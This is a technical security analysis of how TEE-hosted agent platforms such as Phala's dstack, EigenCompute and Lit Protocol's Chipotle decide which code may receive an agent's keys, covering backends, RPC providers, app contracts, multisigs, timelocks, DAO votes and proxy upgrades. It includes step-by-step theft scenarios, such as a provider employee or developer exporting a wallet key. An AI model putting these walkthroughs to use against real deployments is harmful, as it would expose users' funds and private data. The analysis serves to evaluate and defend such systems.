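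According to Phala, the device ID comes from the PPID, an identifier of the physical platform. Without a device list, the KMS accepts any genuine TDX machine, including one that an attacker owns and can open and probe. With a list, the attacker also needs access to a listed machine. The list slows recovery, however, because someone must add a replacement server before the KMS will release keys to it. In its walkthrough for Google's cloud, dstack (2026) warns that the device ID in the machine's log is a dummy, the SHA-256 hash of an empty string, and that operators must get the real one to register from the KMS's own attestation page.

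The evidence required depends on the hardware. On Google's cloud, the machine must provide a valid TDX quote and a valid second quote, from a virtual security chip, that contains a hash of the first. AMD's equivalent of TDX uses one measurement for everything from the firmware to the kernel command line. According to Lit Protocol, a project that runs its service on dstack, the hash of the application's identity goes into a separate field that stays fixed for the life of the machine. An Amazon Nitro enclave packs the operating system and the application into one image, so a single hash serves as both image hash and compose hash. In dstack's Nitro example, that image also contains the KMS address, so changing the address changes the measurement.

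All of these checks happen when a machine asks for keys. Phala describes revocation as removing an application's measurement from the permitted list, but a running agent already has its keys in memory and in a file. Removing its compose hash stops the next boot but doesn't remove the keys from the running machine.

### The authorisation backend

The backend is a separate program that the KMS calls through a small web interface. For each application that boots, the KMS sends the backend the app_id, compose hash, instance_id, device ID, image hash, firmware status and an aggregate of the measurements. The backend returns a reason and a yes or no, which the KMS relies on. The backend receives no quote, so it cannot check the values it is sent and depends on the KMS to have extracted them correctly.

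dstack's deployment guide offers three kinds for production:

- `auth-simple` reads the permitted values from a configuration file. It reads the file again on every request, so an edit takes effect at the next boot without a restart.
- `auth-eth` reads them from smart contracts.
- A custom backend can be any web service that answers the same requests, with whatever rules its author likes.

A fourth, `auth-mock`, is for testing, and a development KMS can run with no backend at all.

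`auth-simple` runs on the operator's own infrastructure, outside the CVM. The KMS's attestation can show that the KMS requested permission, but not what the file contained or whether the reply really came from `auth-simple`. The example address in dstack's guide also begins with `http`, so the connection to the backend is unencrypted. Anyone who controls that server, or can alter traffic on an unencrypted connection to it, can change a refusal into an approval.

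An attacker who controls the backend can take the agent's keys by making it approve a machine it should reject. Because the backend also decides which operating systems are acceptable, the attacker could boot an image that permits logins, present the agent's app_id, and read the keys as administrator. They would still need a machine with a valid Intel signature, but a cloud customer can rent one. So the people who run the backend, often the hosting provider, have nearly the same power over the agent as someone who holds the root key.

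Lit Protocol's *On-Chain KMS* describes the contract-based version as replacing the provider's backend with a smart contract. The contract does hold the rules, but a program still has to read them. In the walkthrough for Google's cloud, that program, `auth-eth`, runs in a container in the same CVM as the KMS. The KMS's measurements cover it, so the operator cannot replace it unnoticed. Its source of blockchain data remains outside the CVM.

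### False and stale answers about the blockchain

Most programs that use a blockchain query a remote node instead of keeping their own copy. They do this through an interface called RPC, and the node is usually one that a company runs as a service. When a CVM boots, `auth-eth` queries such a provider to check whether the app contract permits the compose hash, and the provider returns true or false.

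Phala argues that every approval step is either a hardware check or a contract read, and that a new compose hash can pass only if the contract's owner signs a transaction. The contract does enforce this, but the answer that reaches the KMS could differ from what the contract holds. Phala's *Threat Model and Security Guarantees* treats RPC providers as untrusted and acknowledges that a malicious one could make the KMS accept unauthorised measurements.

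An attacker who controls the provider could start a CVM under the agent's app_id with a manifest that prints the keys. The contract doesn't list this manifest, but the provider would return true and the KMS would release the keys. This requires no transaction, so the blockchain would hold no record of it for people watching the contract to notice. That defeats the main reason for using a contract, which is to make changes in who may receive keys public.

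A provider can do harm by reporting old data, even if it makes nothing up. If the owner found a flaw in version 1 of the agent and removed its compose hash yesterday, a provider that reports the state from two days ago will still list that hash. The attacker can then boot version 1 with the agent's keys and exploit the flaw. If the old data is instead missing a version that the owner has just approved, the KMS refuses that version, which only causes a delay.

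Phala recommends using several independent providers and having the KMS compare their answers. An attacker would then have to corrupt enough providers to satisfy the comparison rule. If that rule requires unanimity, one faulty provider can stop every boot, so the added safety makes the system somewhat less reliable. Direct mode, the simpler of the two set-ups in the dstack walkthrough, has room for only one provider's address and accepts whatever that provider returns.

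The walkthrough's other set-up uses a light client, a program that checks a provider's answers without storing the blockchain. The client is Helios, which the investment firm a16z publishes, and it runs inside the same CVM. Each block contains a state root, a single hash that commits to the contents of every account and contract. For each value it reads, Helios requires a proof, a short series of hashes that connects the value to the state root. A provider can withhold a proof but cannot forge one for a value the state root doesn't commit to. A proof shows only that a value matches a particular state root, so the light client must also establish which block is genuine.

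In direct mode, the provider's address is in a script that the KMS's measurements cover, so a host that redirected the KMS to its own provider would change those measurements. In light client mode, the address is in a file that no register covers, because it contains a secret access key. A host can replace the address there but gains little, because Helios verifies whatever the new provider returns.

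Helios, the light client, can lag behind the public chain by up to a couple of minutes. If an owner has just approved something, Helios has no proof of the change during that time and the KMS refuses the request, which is the safe way to fail. After a removal, the same delay would leave the old permission valid for a little longer. Helios also depends on providers that serve proofs. The public endpoint for Base's test network has rejected requests for proofs since an update on 20 April 2026, and the walkthrough tells operators to get an address from a commercial provider instead.

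Both modes therefore exist as working configurations, and dstack's ready-made KMS image for this walkthrough includes Helios. But the walkthrough uses a test network and a test release of the operating system. In describing the contract-based service on Phala Cloud, Phala writes only that the KMS "reads the DstackApp contract", not how it connects, so an agent's owner can't assume that either remedy protects the hosted service. The owner may be able to check, because a CVM publishes its manifest by default, and the manifest of a KMS with a light client would list Helios among its containers.

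### What an approved manifest leaves open

Everything described so far protects the compose hash, which in turn protects the text of the manifest. Phala lists more than a dozen fields that the hash covers, including the containers, the scripts, the application's key provider and the file system on its disk. The tools sort the fields alphabetically before hashing so that everyone gets the same hash from the same manifest.

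Phala adds that nobody can run a new container image under an approved hash, because a new image tag changes the hashed text. That is correct for a new tag, but it doesn't cover the case zkSecurity raised, in which somebody puts a different image behind the old tag.

The hash also doesn't cover the values of environment variables. If an agent reads its daily spending limit from a variable called `DAILY_LIMIT`, the approved hash shows that a limit exists but not how large it is. Writing the limit into the container description would make the hash cover it too.

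After the audit, Phala introduced the launch token it had planned as protection for these values. The manifest contains the token's hash, and the CVM refuses to boot unless it also receives the token. This prevents a stranger from starting a copied public manifest with their own values, but it does not stop the host, which was the attacker in zkSecurity's finding. Phala's API page *Set or rotate the app launch token* acknowledges that Phala Cloud and the server's operator can both read the token.

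RTMR3 also excludes two of the host's configuration files. One contains the addresses of services such as the KMS, and the other, `.user-config`, contains settings for the application. zkSecurity recommended measuring both, and Phala responded with documentation on why this was unnecessary. The dstack walkthrough treats `.user-config` as a file that a malicious host could replace. Its startup script, which is measured, accepts only setting names from a fixed list and parses the file as plain data, so a hostile value cannot run as a command. If an agent reads this file without similar precautions, the host can influence the agent even though its hash is approved.

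The list of permitted variable names deserves the closest reading, because permitting some names effectively permits other code to run. For example, `LD_PRELOAD` makes Linux load an extra library into each program it starts, and `PATH` determines where the system looks for programs. dstack passes the permitted variables to its own startup script, which runs with full privileges before the containers start. zkSecurity advises users to be suspicious of a manifest that permits such names, but the KMS still releases the keys if the manifest's hash is on the list of allowed hashes.

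## When the provider decides which code is allowed

A developer who accepts Phala Cloud's default settings lets Phala decide which code receives the agent's keys. Phala runs the default key service, which it calls Cloud KMS or its centralised KMS, and keeps the permissions on its own servers. The May 2026 version of Phala's *Deploying with Onchain KMS* lists this service as the default in both the web dashboard and the command-line tool. Customers get a smart contract only if they select Ethereum or Base, a cheaper blockchain built on Ethereum.

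### An update under Phala's Cloud KMS

To change an agent's code, the developer logs in to Phala Cloud or presents an API key, then sends the new manifest. A March 2026 comparison in Phala's documentation describes this as a "direct API call". Phala's service also assigns the app_id when the developer first provisions the machine. Under the contract-based service, the same update call returns an error until the developer registers the new compose hash on the blockchain.

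Cloud KMS customers don't sign transactions. The command-line tool accepts a wallet's private key, but Phala provides that option only for on-chain transactions. Phala's own servers therefore check a login session or an API key as evidence that the customer wanted an update. According to Lit Protocol, the provider's backend decides which CVMs get keys when there is no contract, and most cloud key services work this way.

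The developer could therefore make an update, and so could anyone who steals the developer's API key. A Phala employee with write access to the permissions, or an intruder who took over the backend, could also add a compose hash without asking the developer. Phala's *Understanding Onchain KMS* concludes that such an intruder would fail against the contract-based service, because the KMS would not find the new hash in the contract. Cloud KMS has no such independent record. Phala may have internal controls, such as a second employee's approval, but outsiders cannot verify them.

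An outsider can still ask the agent for a fresh attestation quote, which identifies the app_id, the current compose hash and the KMS that supplied the keys. The quote doesn't list the permitted hashes or any earlier versions. Someone who requests a quote every hour could miss a version that ran for ten minutes. Even more frequent requests could miss a version running on another machine, because each quote covers only one machine.

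The app_id helps an outsider find out which arrangement an agent uses. Under the contract-based service, the app_id is also the address of the app contract. If a search for that address on Ethereum and Base finds no app contract, no contract on those chains governs the agent's code.

### Reading the root key and choosing the code

Phala has a reasonable argument that its operators cannot read the root key. According to Phala's *dstack Whitepaper*, the first KMS node generates the key as a random number, each node runs in its own TEE, and a node shares the key with another only after verifying that other node's attestation. The KMS code is open, so reviewers can look for backdoors. If the Cloud KMS nodes follow this design, an administrator at Phala can start and stop them without learning the root key.

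But this argument doesn't settle who chooses the code that receives the derived keys. Suppose nobody has ever seen the root key, and an agent with the app_id A runs audited code whose compose hash is H1. An employee of the provider wants the money in the agent's wallet and proceeds as follows:

1. The employee writes a manifest whose only container calls `getKey` with the wallet's path and sends the result to an outside server. Its compose hash is H2.
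2. The employee adds H2 to the permitted list for A.
3. The employee starts a CVM with the app_id A and the new manifest on one of the provider's machines.
4. The KMS finds genuine hardware, an approved operating system and a permitted compose hash, so it releases A's keys.
5. The container sends out the wallet's private key, and the employee removes H2 from the list.

The employee now has a copy of the original agent's wallet key, even though every check worked as designed and the root key never left the KMS. The original agent is still running H1, and its quotes still match the audited code.

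The same steps would expose the agent's passwords, because the KMS would give the employee's CVM the same environment key as the developer's CVM, and the provider already stores the encrypted environment variables. Phala's deployment guide says that neither Phala Cloud nor a server's operator can read these variables, because only the CVM receives the key that decrypts them. That protection depends on the key going only to the developer's CVM.

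Phala writes in the whitepaper that unauthorised code cannot reach an application's data "regardless of administrative privileges". The passage is about applications under governance contracts. An administrator at Phala can't change which code is authorised for those applications, but can for applications under Cloud KMS.

A contract that strictly limits which code is allowed would not protect against an operator who could read the root key. An owner who wants to exclude the provider therefore needs protection against both unwanted code and access to the root key.

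### A permitted list on the developer's own servers

Developers who distrust Phala can run dstack on their own TDX hardware, and dstack describes two ways to do so. In a development deployment, the KMS runs on the host, outside any CVM, and dstack warns that this mode has no security guarantees. The server's administrator could presumably read the root keys from disk.

In a production deployment, the KMS runs in a CVM, and the developer can keep the permitted list in the file that `auth-simple` reads. For example, when a developer deploys dstack's gateway, the script prints the compose hash and pauses so that the developer can add it to the file, which requires nobody else's approval.

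If one party runs the host, the KMS, the backend and the agent, it can follow the five steps above without anyone's help, so the hardware doesn't protect outsiders from that party. The hardware still protects the party itself, because someone who steals the server's disk gets only encrypted data, and someone who breaks into the host cannot read the agent's memory. The second protection fails if the backend runs on the same host, because the intruder can edit the file.

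If the backend moves to another organisation, so that a hosting company runs the servers and the developer keeps the file, the company cannot approve new code by itself. The developer can still approve any code and run it on a rented TDX machine. Listing permitted devices doesn't restrain the developer either, because the device list is in the same file.

The file also controls access to the root keys. A new KMS node can request copies of them from an existing node, which sends them if the backend approves the new node's measurements. Someone who controls the file could therefore approve a modified KMS build that prints the keys. Because one person can choose both the agent's code and the KMS program that holds the root keys, the two protections that were separate in the previous example both fail.

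An operator could publish the list of permitted code, perhaps in a public repository with a full history. But users would have no proof that the backend was reading the published file.

### What the 2025 audit covered

zkSecurity assigned two consultants to its dstack audit, which ran from 26 May to 13 June 2025. They reviewed the libraries for attested connections, the guest agent, the setup tool that runs when a CVM boots, and the recipes and scripts that produce the operating system image. The KMS program was outside their scope, but they came across one of its weaknesses while examining the script that a manifest can run before its containers start.

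The test setup did not check compose hashes, so a malicious host could add a script that leaked an application's keys. zkSecurity rated the finding medium severity and identified three ways the secrets could leak: error messages, the channel through which the CVM reports its progress to the host, and an ordinary network connection. The attack required no access to the root key, so derived keys could reach the wrong code even while the root key stayed secret.

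The "default KMS" in the finding's title is the KMS that launched automatically when someone followed dstack's README, not the default on Phala Cloud. zkSecurity did not review Phala's hosted service, so the finding is not evidence that the service ignores compose hashes or that it checks them properly.

zkSecurity recommended that the default setup require an update policy, or at least give users clear instructions. It also suggested limiting what the script could do and the privileges it ran with. Phala addressed the finding in its documentation, so a developer who followed the test setup without reading the warning would have remained exposed. dstack has since made one related default safer: `auth-simple` now rejects every KMS build if its list of approved builds is empty.

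zkSecurity cited this finding when it advised Phala to commission a further audit of the KMS, because it showed that the first had overlooked some of the interactions between the KMS and the components under review. There appears to be no published audit of the KMS since then. In May 2026, Phala's *dstack Security Audit* still presented the 2025 engagement, and zkSecurity's *Audit Reports* shows one entry for Phala among those from May to September 2025. A private review, or one by another firm, remains possible.

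Phala nevertheless tells customers in its *Security Audit Report* that zkSecurity "independently validated" Phala Cloud's security. That claim is too broad, because the audit covered only parts of two public code repositories. It did not cover the KMS or the backend that records permissions for Cloud KMS customers. An owner worried about who can obtain an agent's keys should treat both as unaudited.

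### EigenCompute and its single operator

EigenLabs' EigenCompute service also runs containers in TDX machines and gives them lasting keys. According to *EigenCompute KMS*, the service derives a mnemonic from each application's ID. A mnemonic is a sequence of ordinary words from which wallet software can calculate any number of keys. The application can use it to create wallets on Ethereum, Solana and other blockchains, generate the keys that secure its website, and encrypt its database. A copy of the mnemonic would therefore expose all of these.

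The mnemonic stays the same when the developer upgrades the application. EigenLabs presents this as a persistent identity that lets the program "act autonomously onchain". As in dstack, a new version of an agent therefore controls the old version's money.

The July 2026 version of EigenLabs' *Security and Trust Model* acknowledges that the company has access to the KMS keys and could in theory decrypt customers' environment variables. That passage doesn't mention the mnemonics, but if they come from the same keys, as the fixed derivation suggests, EigenLabs could calculate them too. The same page states that EigenLabs cannot read the memory of a customer's TEE. That can be true even if the company can calculate the mnemonics, because doing so wouldn't require reading the agent's memory.

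This makes EigenCompute's design weaker than Phala's. To get an agent's keys, Phala's operators would have to approve and run new code, and that code would at least have to go through the KMS. Someone at EigenLabs who used the KMS keys directly would not have to change the agent or its code.

EigenLabs plans to divide the secret among several operators. Successive versions of its documentation, two of them preview builds, give different accounts of its progress:

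| Version | Who runs the KMS | State of the plan |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025, preview | EigenLabs, with one node in Google's cloud | Release planned for the first quarter of 2026 |
| May 2026, preview | EigenLabs, with several nodes | EigenLabs could combine the key shares; other operators to join in the following months |
| July 2026, public site | EigenLabs, as the single operator | In development |

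The May preview of EigenLabs' *Security and Trust Model* implies that the company had already split the key into shares, but the July version lists that work as unfinished. The preview may have described software that EigenLabs had not yet released to customers. Either way, EigenLabs was the only operator, and the plan was behind the schedule set in December.

The planned system uses a threshold scheme, in which a fixed number of nodes must cooperate to use the key. EigenLabs intends to require two-thirds of the operators, rounded up. With seven operators, any five could supply an application's secrets, so the service would survive the loss of two, but five dishonest operators could also collude to recover the secrets. The protection depends on the operators being separate organisations, because EigenLabs could recover the secrets alone if it ran all seven nodes.

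Even with independent operators, the developer could upgrade an agent to a version that empties its wallet, because the new version would receive the same mnemonic. Outsiders would also have difficulty checking the code. In July 2026, EigenLabs still listed public attestation endpoints and reproducible builds as in development.

### Why a developer might accept the provider's control

The provider's control makes routine work easier. Under Phala's Cloud KMS, an update takes one request, costs nothing beyond the hosting, and does not wait for a blockchain. If a server fails, the developer does not have to register the replacement machine in a contract before the agent can get its keys.

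Cloud KMS saves developers little in fees. Phala's command-line tool requires a balance of 0.001 ETH before it will deploy a contract, but a transaction on Base costs a fraction of a cent. On Ethereum, Phala advises developers to budget a few dollars. The greater benefit is that developers have no wallet to protect. Phala warns that a private key passed to the command-line tool can remain in the shell's history, and it recommends moving ownership of the contract to a safer arrangement after the first deployment. Cloud KMS customers avoid that work, although they still have to protect their API key.

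The strongest argument for letting the provider decide is probably that it can help developers recover from mistakes. A developer who loses a password can ask the provider to restore access, as with any hosting company. If an app contract decides instead and its only owner loses the wallet key, nobody can approve another version, and the agent may have to keep running code with a serious fault. A provider could also undo a thief's update quickly, perhaps before the new code had spent anything. The provider can do these things only because it can approve code without the developer's signature, and a dishonest employee could use the same power.

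For an internal agent with a small balance, this may be a good trade-off. The company already relies on its hosting provider for much else, and the TEE still keeps other intruders out of the agent's memory. But it is a poor basis for claiming publicly that an agent alone controls its money, because both the provider and the developer can give the wallet to new code without leaving a public record.

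A developer who expects to make that promise later should choose the contract at the start. Moving an existing agent from Cloud KMS to a contract would change its app_id and therefore its wallet address, so the old version would have to send its money to the new address before shutting down.

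## When a smart contract decides, and what its owner can do

Phala's contract-based service keeps the list of code that may receive an agent's keys on a public blockchain, and Phala's servers cannot change it. An employee of the provider can therefore no longer add a compose hash and collect the keys. But the contract's owner can add any hash at any time.

### What the app contract holds

Each application has its own contract, the app contract, which developers create through the shared KMS contract. According to Phala, one transaction creates the app contract and enters its first compose hash and its first device. The wallet that signs this transaction becomes the owner. From then on, every change needs the owner's signature:

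| Change | Function | Effect on key requests |
|---|---|---|
| Permit a version of the code | `addComposeHash` | The KMS releases the agent's keys to machines running it |
| Forbid a version | `removeComposeHash` | The KMS refuses machines that boot it |
| Permit or remove a server | `addDevice`, `removeDevice` | The KMS accepts or refuses that physical machine |
| Permit every server | `setAllowAnyDevice` | The KMS ignores the device list |
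| Hand over control | `transferOwnership` | The new owner gets all these powers and the old one loses them |

Phala's servers offer to calculate the compose hash, and the developer can sign whatever value they return. An intruder on those servers could not sign for the owner, but could try to obtain the signature by deception, showing the developer the hash of a different manifest. Developers can prevent this by calculating the hash themselves with a function in Phala's software kit. (Phala's *Multisig and Governance* calls the value a keccak256 hash, but the rest of Phala's documentation specifies SHA-256.)

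### From version 1 to version 2

Suppose an agent's wallet holds 50,000 dollars that users have deposited. Version 1 of its code, with the compose hash H1, pays any one recipient at most 100 dollars a day. The developer's own wallet owns the app contract, as it does by default. The developer can take the money as follows:

1. The developer writes version 2, which has no limit, and calculates its compose hash, H2.
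2. The developer signs `addComposeHash` with H2.
3. The developer starts version 2 under the agent's existing app_id.
4. The KMS finds H2 in the contract and releases the same keys that version 1 had, because the compose hash plays no part in deriving them.
5. Version 2 sends the 50,000 dollars to the developer.

To the users in this example, the developer is an administrator with complete power over their money. Phala's *TEEs Secured by Ethereum* (2025) sums up the contract-based design as "admins are obsolete; code is sovereign", but that is roughly right only about administrators at Phala. The article acknowledges near its end that designing the governance is a challenge of its own.

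The public can see the transaction in step 2 as soon as it is in a block. It shows the contract's address, the function and the 32 bytes of H2, but no source code or manifest. H2 is a hash, so nobody can work backwards from it to the manifest. If the developer publishes version 2's manifest, anyone can hash it and compare it with H2. Otherwise, observers know only that an unknown program may now receive the keys. Steps 2 to 5 can take only a few minutes, so even an alert observer might not learn of the change until the money leaves.

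A published manifest points to container images, but an image may not match the source code that reviewers have read. Zhou and colleagues note that a developer can build from different code, or an attacker can tamper with the build or the compiler. Their remedies are reproducible builds, which others can repeat, and builds inside a TEE, which produce evidence of the source used. *Verifying TEE Applications* cautions that building inside a TEE guarantees the integrity of the build but not the quality of the code. Someone therefore still has to review the code for version 2, preferably before it runs.

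### The stealthy deployer

In the stealthy deployer attack, a developer secretly installs a malicious version and later replaces it. Zhou and Yin's answer is that every change in who may receive keys must begin on-chain. In the example, this keeps the approval of H2 in the blockchain's history permanently. If the developer later removes H2 from the list, the removal adds another entry without erasing the approval. An auditor who finds a hash that matches no published release can ask the developer for the manifest, and has reason to be suspicious if the developer cannot produce it.

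This should deter a company that wants to keep its customers, but it will do much less to deter an anonymous developer, or anyone who expects to gain more from one theft than from years of honest operation. The principle also doesn't make the upgrade itself any harder. Zhou and Yin claim only that it brings security to the level of existing smart contracts, and they acknowledge that similar attacks on upgradable contracts had already happened.

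The claim that a multisig cannot mitigate the attack seems too strong. If the signers are independent of the deployer and read the code, they can refuse the malicious version, and the attack fails whether or not outsiders are watching. The claim does hold if the signers all work for the deployer or approve hashes without checking them.

### Changes that the blockchain does not record

In Phala's account of a boot, the KMS only reads the app contract, which leaves no trace on the blockchain. The public record therefore shows approvals but not key releases, although *TEEs Secured by Ethereum* claims that every release of a key is tied to an on-chain event. If a developer added H2 in March among the hashes of several routine releases and first booted it in October, the blockchain would show only the March approval.

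Old versions pose a related problem because a hash remains permitted until the owner removes it. An operator can therefore return to an earlier version without any transaction. This is convenient after a bad release, but it also lets the operator run a version with a known flaw using the agent's current keys. *Multisig and Governance* describes the approved hash of an abandoned update as harmless because nobody uses it, but that is true only while it remains unused. A careful owner would remove each old hash once its successor has proved reliable, although going back would then require another signature.

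Changes to settings can bypass the contract. Phala says in its developer documentation that only the contract's owner can authorise updates to environment variables, but also says on the same page that new values for existing variables can be set with a single API call. Only a change in the set of variable names requires a new compose hash. If version 1 reads its limit from an environment variable, someone with access to the developer's Phala Cloud account could raise it from 100 dollars to a million without the owner's signature, whoever the owner is.

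The contract also has no function that lists its permitted hashes. An observer can only submit a hash and learn whether it is permitted. To find every version that could receive the keys today, the observer has to go through all the additions and removals since the contract was created.

### One wallet or several signers

When one wallet owns the contract, the people who could give the agent's keys to new code are the developer, anyone who steals the wallet's private key, and anyone who can force the developer to sign. Phala's *On-chain Governance Model* describes direct control by a single administrator as suitable for development and testing but not for production.

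For production, Phala recommends a multisig, usually a Safe, which is a widely used contract wallet that acts only when enough of its signers agree. The developer calls `transferOwnership` with the Safe's address. After that, an update has three phases, which Phala calls prepare, approve and commit:

1. The operator submits the new manifest to Phala Cloud, which calculates the compose hash and issues a token that is valid for 14 days.
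2. The signers approve `addComposeHash` in the Safe. Phala Cloud takes no part in this.
3. Somebody with the token tells Phala Cloud that the transaction has gone through. Phala's servers check the contract and restart the CVM with the new code.

The operator never needs the owner's key, and the agent runs its old code until the third phase. But that phase controls only the restart of the CVM on Phala Cloud. The KMS checks the contract, not Phala's token, so once the signers have approved H2, a second machine running it under the same app_id could receive the keys while the original agent keeps running unchanged. The second machine would have to be a permitted device, but the signers can add a device and a compose hash in one batch.

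Someone could misuse the agent's keys in this way only if enough signers to reach the threshold colluded, had their keys stolen or were deceived. Deception is a real possibility because Safe's interface shows signers a 32-byte hash but cannot verify that it belongs to the reviewed code. Phala warns signers to compare the hash with the release it came from.

*On-chain Governance Model* recommends five to seven signers from at least two organisations and a threshold of at least two-thirds, such as four of six. One organisation could still approve anything alone if it had four of the six signers. To prevent this, every organisation must have too few signers to reach the threshold, as when two organisations have three each. Zhou and colleagues imagine a mixture of core developers, security auditors and community representatives, and the same limit would have to apply to each group.

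This slows repairs, which according to Phala take minutes to hours instead of seconds. If the group loses so many keys that it can't reach the signing threshold, nobody can ever approve another version.

### What a delay gives the agent and its users

A timelock is a contract that holds an approved action for a fixed time before anyone can execute it. Phala suggests 24 to 72 hours for production. Phala's *Deploy On-chain KMS Smart Contracts* describes the usual arrangement, in which a Safe schedules an action in the timelock, and the Safe or anyone else executes it after the delay. The people who control the Safe could still give the agent's keys to new code, but they would have to schedule the change publicly and wait out the delay.

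The delay is binding only if the timelock owns the contract. *Deploy On-chain KMS Smart Contracts* transfers ownership to the timelock, whereas Phala's *Governance Operations* tells operators to check that the Safe is the owner. If a Safe owns the contract directly, its signers can call `addComposeHash` without waiting, unless the Safe has a further restriction. An outsider who wants to rely on the delay should therefore read the owner's address from the contract and check that it is the timelock's.

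During the delay, users of the agent can withdraw deposits, cancel any permission they gave it to spend from their own wallets, and stop sending it private information. Lido DAO's *LIP-28* did this for Lido, a service that stakes ether for its users, by putting a timelock of variable length between a decision by Lido's voters and its execution, so that users who objected could leave first. The delay is useful because it gives users time to leave, so users of an agent that has no way to return deposits would get only a warning.

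Version 1 of the agent could also be written to watch its own app contract and return all deposits when a new hash enters the queue. But the limit of 100 dollars a day per recipient would let it return only about 300 dollars to each user during a 72-hour delay. Version 1 would therefore need to exempt refunds from the limit, and the auditors would have to check whether someone could use that exemption to steal.

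The refunds also have to go to wallets the agent doesn't control. Version 2 will inherit the keys to all the agent's own wallets, so it could still spend any money moved between them.

A hostile operator could interfere with this escape, because the agent reads the blockchain through a network that the host controls. The operator can cut the connection until the delay is over. The operator might also feed the agent false data about the queue, to hide an update or to trigger refunds when no update is queued. A light client inside the CVM would detect forged data, but it could not restore the connection.

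Private data is harder to protect than money. A refund is final once the blockchain has recorded it. Version 1 can also erase its users' messages from the disk during the delay, but the host may have an earlier copy of the encrypted disk, and version 2 will receive the key for that copy too.

Users who object to a queued update may not be able to stop it. *Governance Operations* advises operators to cancel outdated proposals, so some people may have the power to cancel, but they are the people who govern the contract, and the queue won't stop them if they intend to steal from the agent.

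The timelock also delays the removal of a dangerous version, and Phala stresses that nobody can skip it in an emergency. If the owner discovers that version 1 leaks its wallet key, removing H1 takes 24 to 72 hours, during which anyone can see the queued removal and infer that something may be wrong with H1. An owner contract could delay additions but allow immediate removals, since Phala accepts any contract that can make the necessary calls. That would probably be better for an agent with money, although whoever could remove versions immediately could also keep the agent from restarting.

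### Putting new code to a vote

A contract can also belong to a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), in which holders of a token vote on proposals. *TEEs Secured by Ethereum* gives the example of a DAO that runs bots with private keys and must approve any change to their logic. A small group of signers then cannot replace the code unless it holds enough tokens to pass a proposal.

However, anyone who can buy or borrow enough votes, or persuade enough voters, can do so too. A proposal on Tally, a website for DAO voting, describes this danger for a treasury governed by the GTC token, where an attack becomes profitable when a quorum costs less than the assets the voters control. For example, if enough votes to pass a proposal cost $200,000 and the agent's wallet holds $1 million, an attacker can buy the votes, approve a program that exports the key, and make a profit even if the tokens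 become worthless. The attack costs less when turnout is low.

The same proposal points out that defenders have to watch constantly because an attacker needs to succeed only once, and that a timelock by itself does not include a veto. Its remedy was to move liquid assets from the voting contract to a multisig, which protects against bought votes by returning power to a few identifiable people.

Most token holders voting on whether code is safe will not read the manifest or repeat the build, so they will depend on somebody's recommendation. An attacker who persuades the reviewers they trust may not need to buy any tokens.

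### A contract that nobody owns

An owner can give up control by transferring ownership to an address that nobody can sign for. Phala warns developers against doing this by accident, through a mistyped address or a contract that can't forward the necessary calls, because they would permanently lose the ability to update the agent. A developer might do it deliberately to promise users that version 1 will never be replaced.

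Users should check which address the developer chose. An ordinary-looking new address proves nothing, because the developer may have kept its private key. A contract would be more convincing if its published code had no function for calling other contracts.

The list should also contain only the intended version when it freezes. If it contains both H1 and the hash of an older, flawed version, the flawed version will be permitted forever, so the developer has to remove the old hash before giving up ownership.

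After that, nobody can repair version 1. If it contains an error that lets strangers withdraw money, the error remains, and nobody can even forbid the faulty version. The agent may also be unable to start again, for reasons that have nothing to do with its own code:

- If the contract permits only two servers, the agent can never get its keys again once both have failed. Permitting every device before giving up ownership avoids this, but lets an attacker use hardware of their own choosing.
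- The KMS also requires an approved operating system image, and the KMS contract's owner controls that list. The manifest does not fix the image, so version 1 could move to a newer one as long as that image still accepts its manifest.
- Companies change the services that an agent calls. If the provider of its language model retires the interface that version 1 uses, the agent may have its keys and be unable to do anything useful with them.

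A locked-out agent can't send its money anywhere. Its developer could reduce this risk by keeping the money in a separate smart contract that refunds depositors after, say, 90 days without a signature from the agent. But the refund rule would need its own audit.

Even when an app contract has no owner, other people may still be able to change the values of environment variables or the image behind a changeable tag. Giving up ownership of the app contract also doesn't remove anyone's control of the KMS contract or the root key.

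### Replacing the rules of the contract

All these arrangements depend on the app contract's rules staying fixed. A contract's code normally can't change, but developers often put a proxy in front of it. The proxy keeps the address and the stored data, and passes each call to a second contract, called the implementation. Anyone who can point the proxy to a different implementation can change the rules without changing the address.

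*Multisig and Governance* confirms that the app contract is a proxy, but this doesn't establish whether anyone can replace its rules. ERC1967Proxy, a standard proxy type from OpenZeppelin, which develops widely used contract libraries, is not upgradeable by default. A common way to make a proxy upgradeable, known as UUPS, is to put an upgrade function in the implementation. According to OpenZeppelin's *UUPS Proxy*, access control limits who can call that function, for example to the owner alone.

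Phala states that the KMS contract uses UUPS, and *Governance Operations* lists replacing a proxy's implementation among common governance actions. An outsider should therefore assume that the app contract's owner can also replace that contract's rules, unless the source code of its current implementation prevents this.

An owner with this power could bypass `addComposeHash` by installing an implementation that returns true for every compose hash, booting a program that exports the wallet key, and then restoring the original implementation. Both replacements would be visible on the blockchain, but someone who watched only for new compose hashes would miss them. A timelock that owned the contract would also delay the replacements. If the contract has no owner, no one can call an upgrade function restricted to the owner.

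The KMS contract's owner can change the app implementation address. Since each proxy stores its own implementation address, this presumably affects only app contracts that developers create later. An agent's owner can check this by reading both contracts' source code.

### Lit Protocol's Chipotle on Base

One example is Chipotle, a service that Lit Protocol runs on dstack. Its app contract is on Base, at an address beginning 0x3F91, and is owned by a Safe with four signers. Any two of them can change the list of permitted code, according to Lit Protocol's *Upgrade Governance*. There is no timelock, so a change takes effect as soon as two signers approve it and someone executes the transaction.

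Lit says that for each release, its automated build system produces an image from reviewed code in a GitHub repository, signs it, and records the signature in Rekor, a public log. The manifest identifies the image by its hash rather than by a changeable tag. Before approving a release, each signer is supposed to trace the image to the reviewed code, recalculate the compose hash, and read what has changed since the previous release. Outsiders can also check what code the 32-byte hash represents. The Safe, however, enforces only the number of signatures, so it would accept two from signers who had checked nothing.

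Lit Protocol also publishes commands for three checks that anyone can run:

| Check | What a positive result shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The compose hash reported by the service is on the contract's list | The owner has permitted that version | Which other versions the list permits, and whether the service reported its hash truthfully |
| The contract's owner is the expected Safe | Changes have to go through that Safe | Who has the signing keys, and how many signatures the Safe requires |
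| The app_id reported by the service matches the contract's address | The reported identity belongs to this contract and not a lookalike | Whether the machine that answered really has that identity |

The first and third checks take their values from an ordinary web response, which a dishonest server could invent. A fresh attestation quote would show whether the values are true, and Lit has a longer guide covering the hardware evidence. For the second check, further commands return the Safe's threshold and its signers' addresses, but not who has the corresponding keys or whether one person has two of them.

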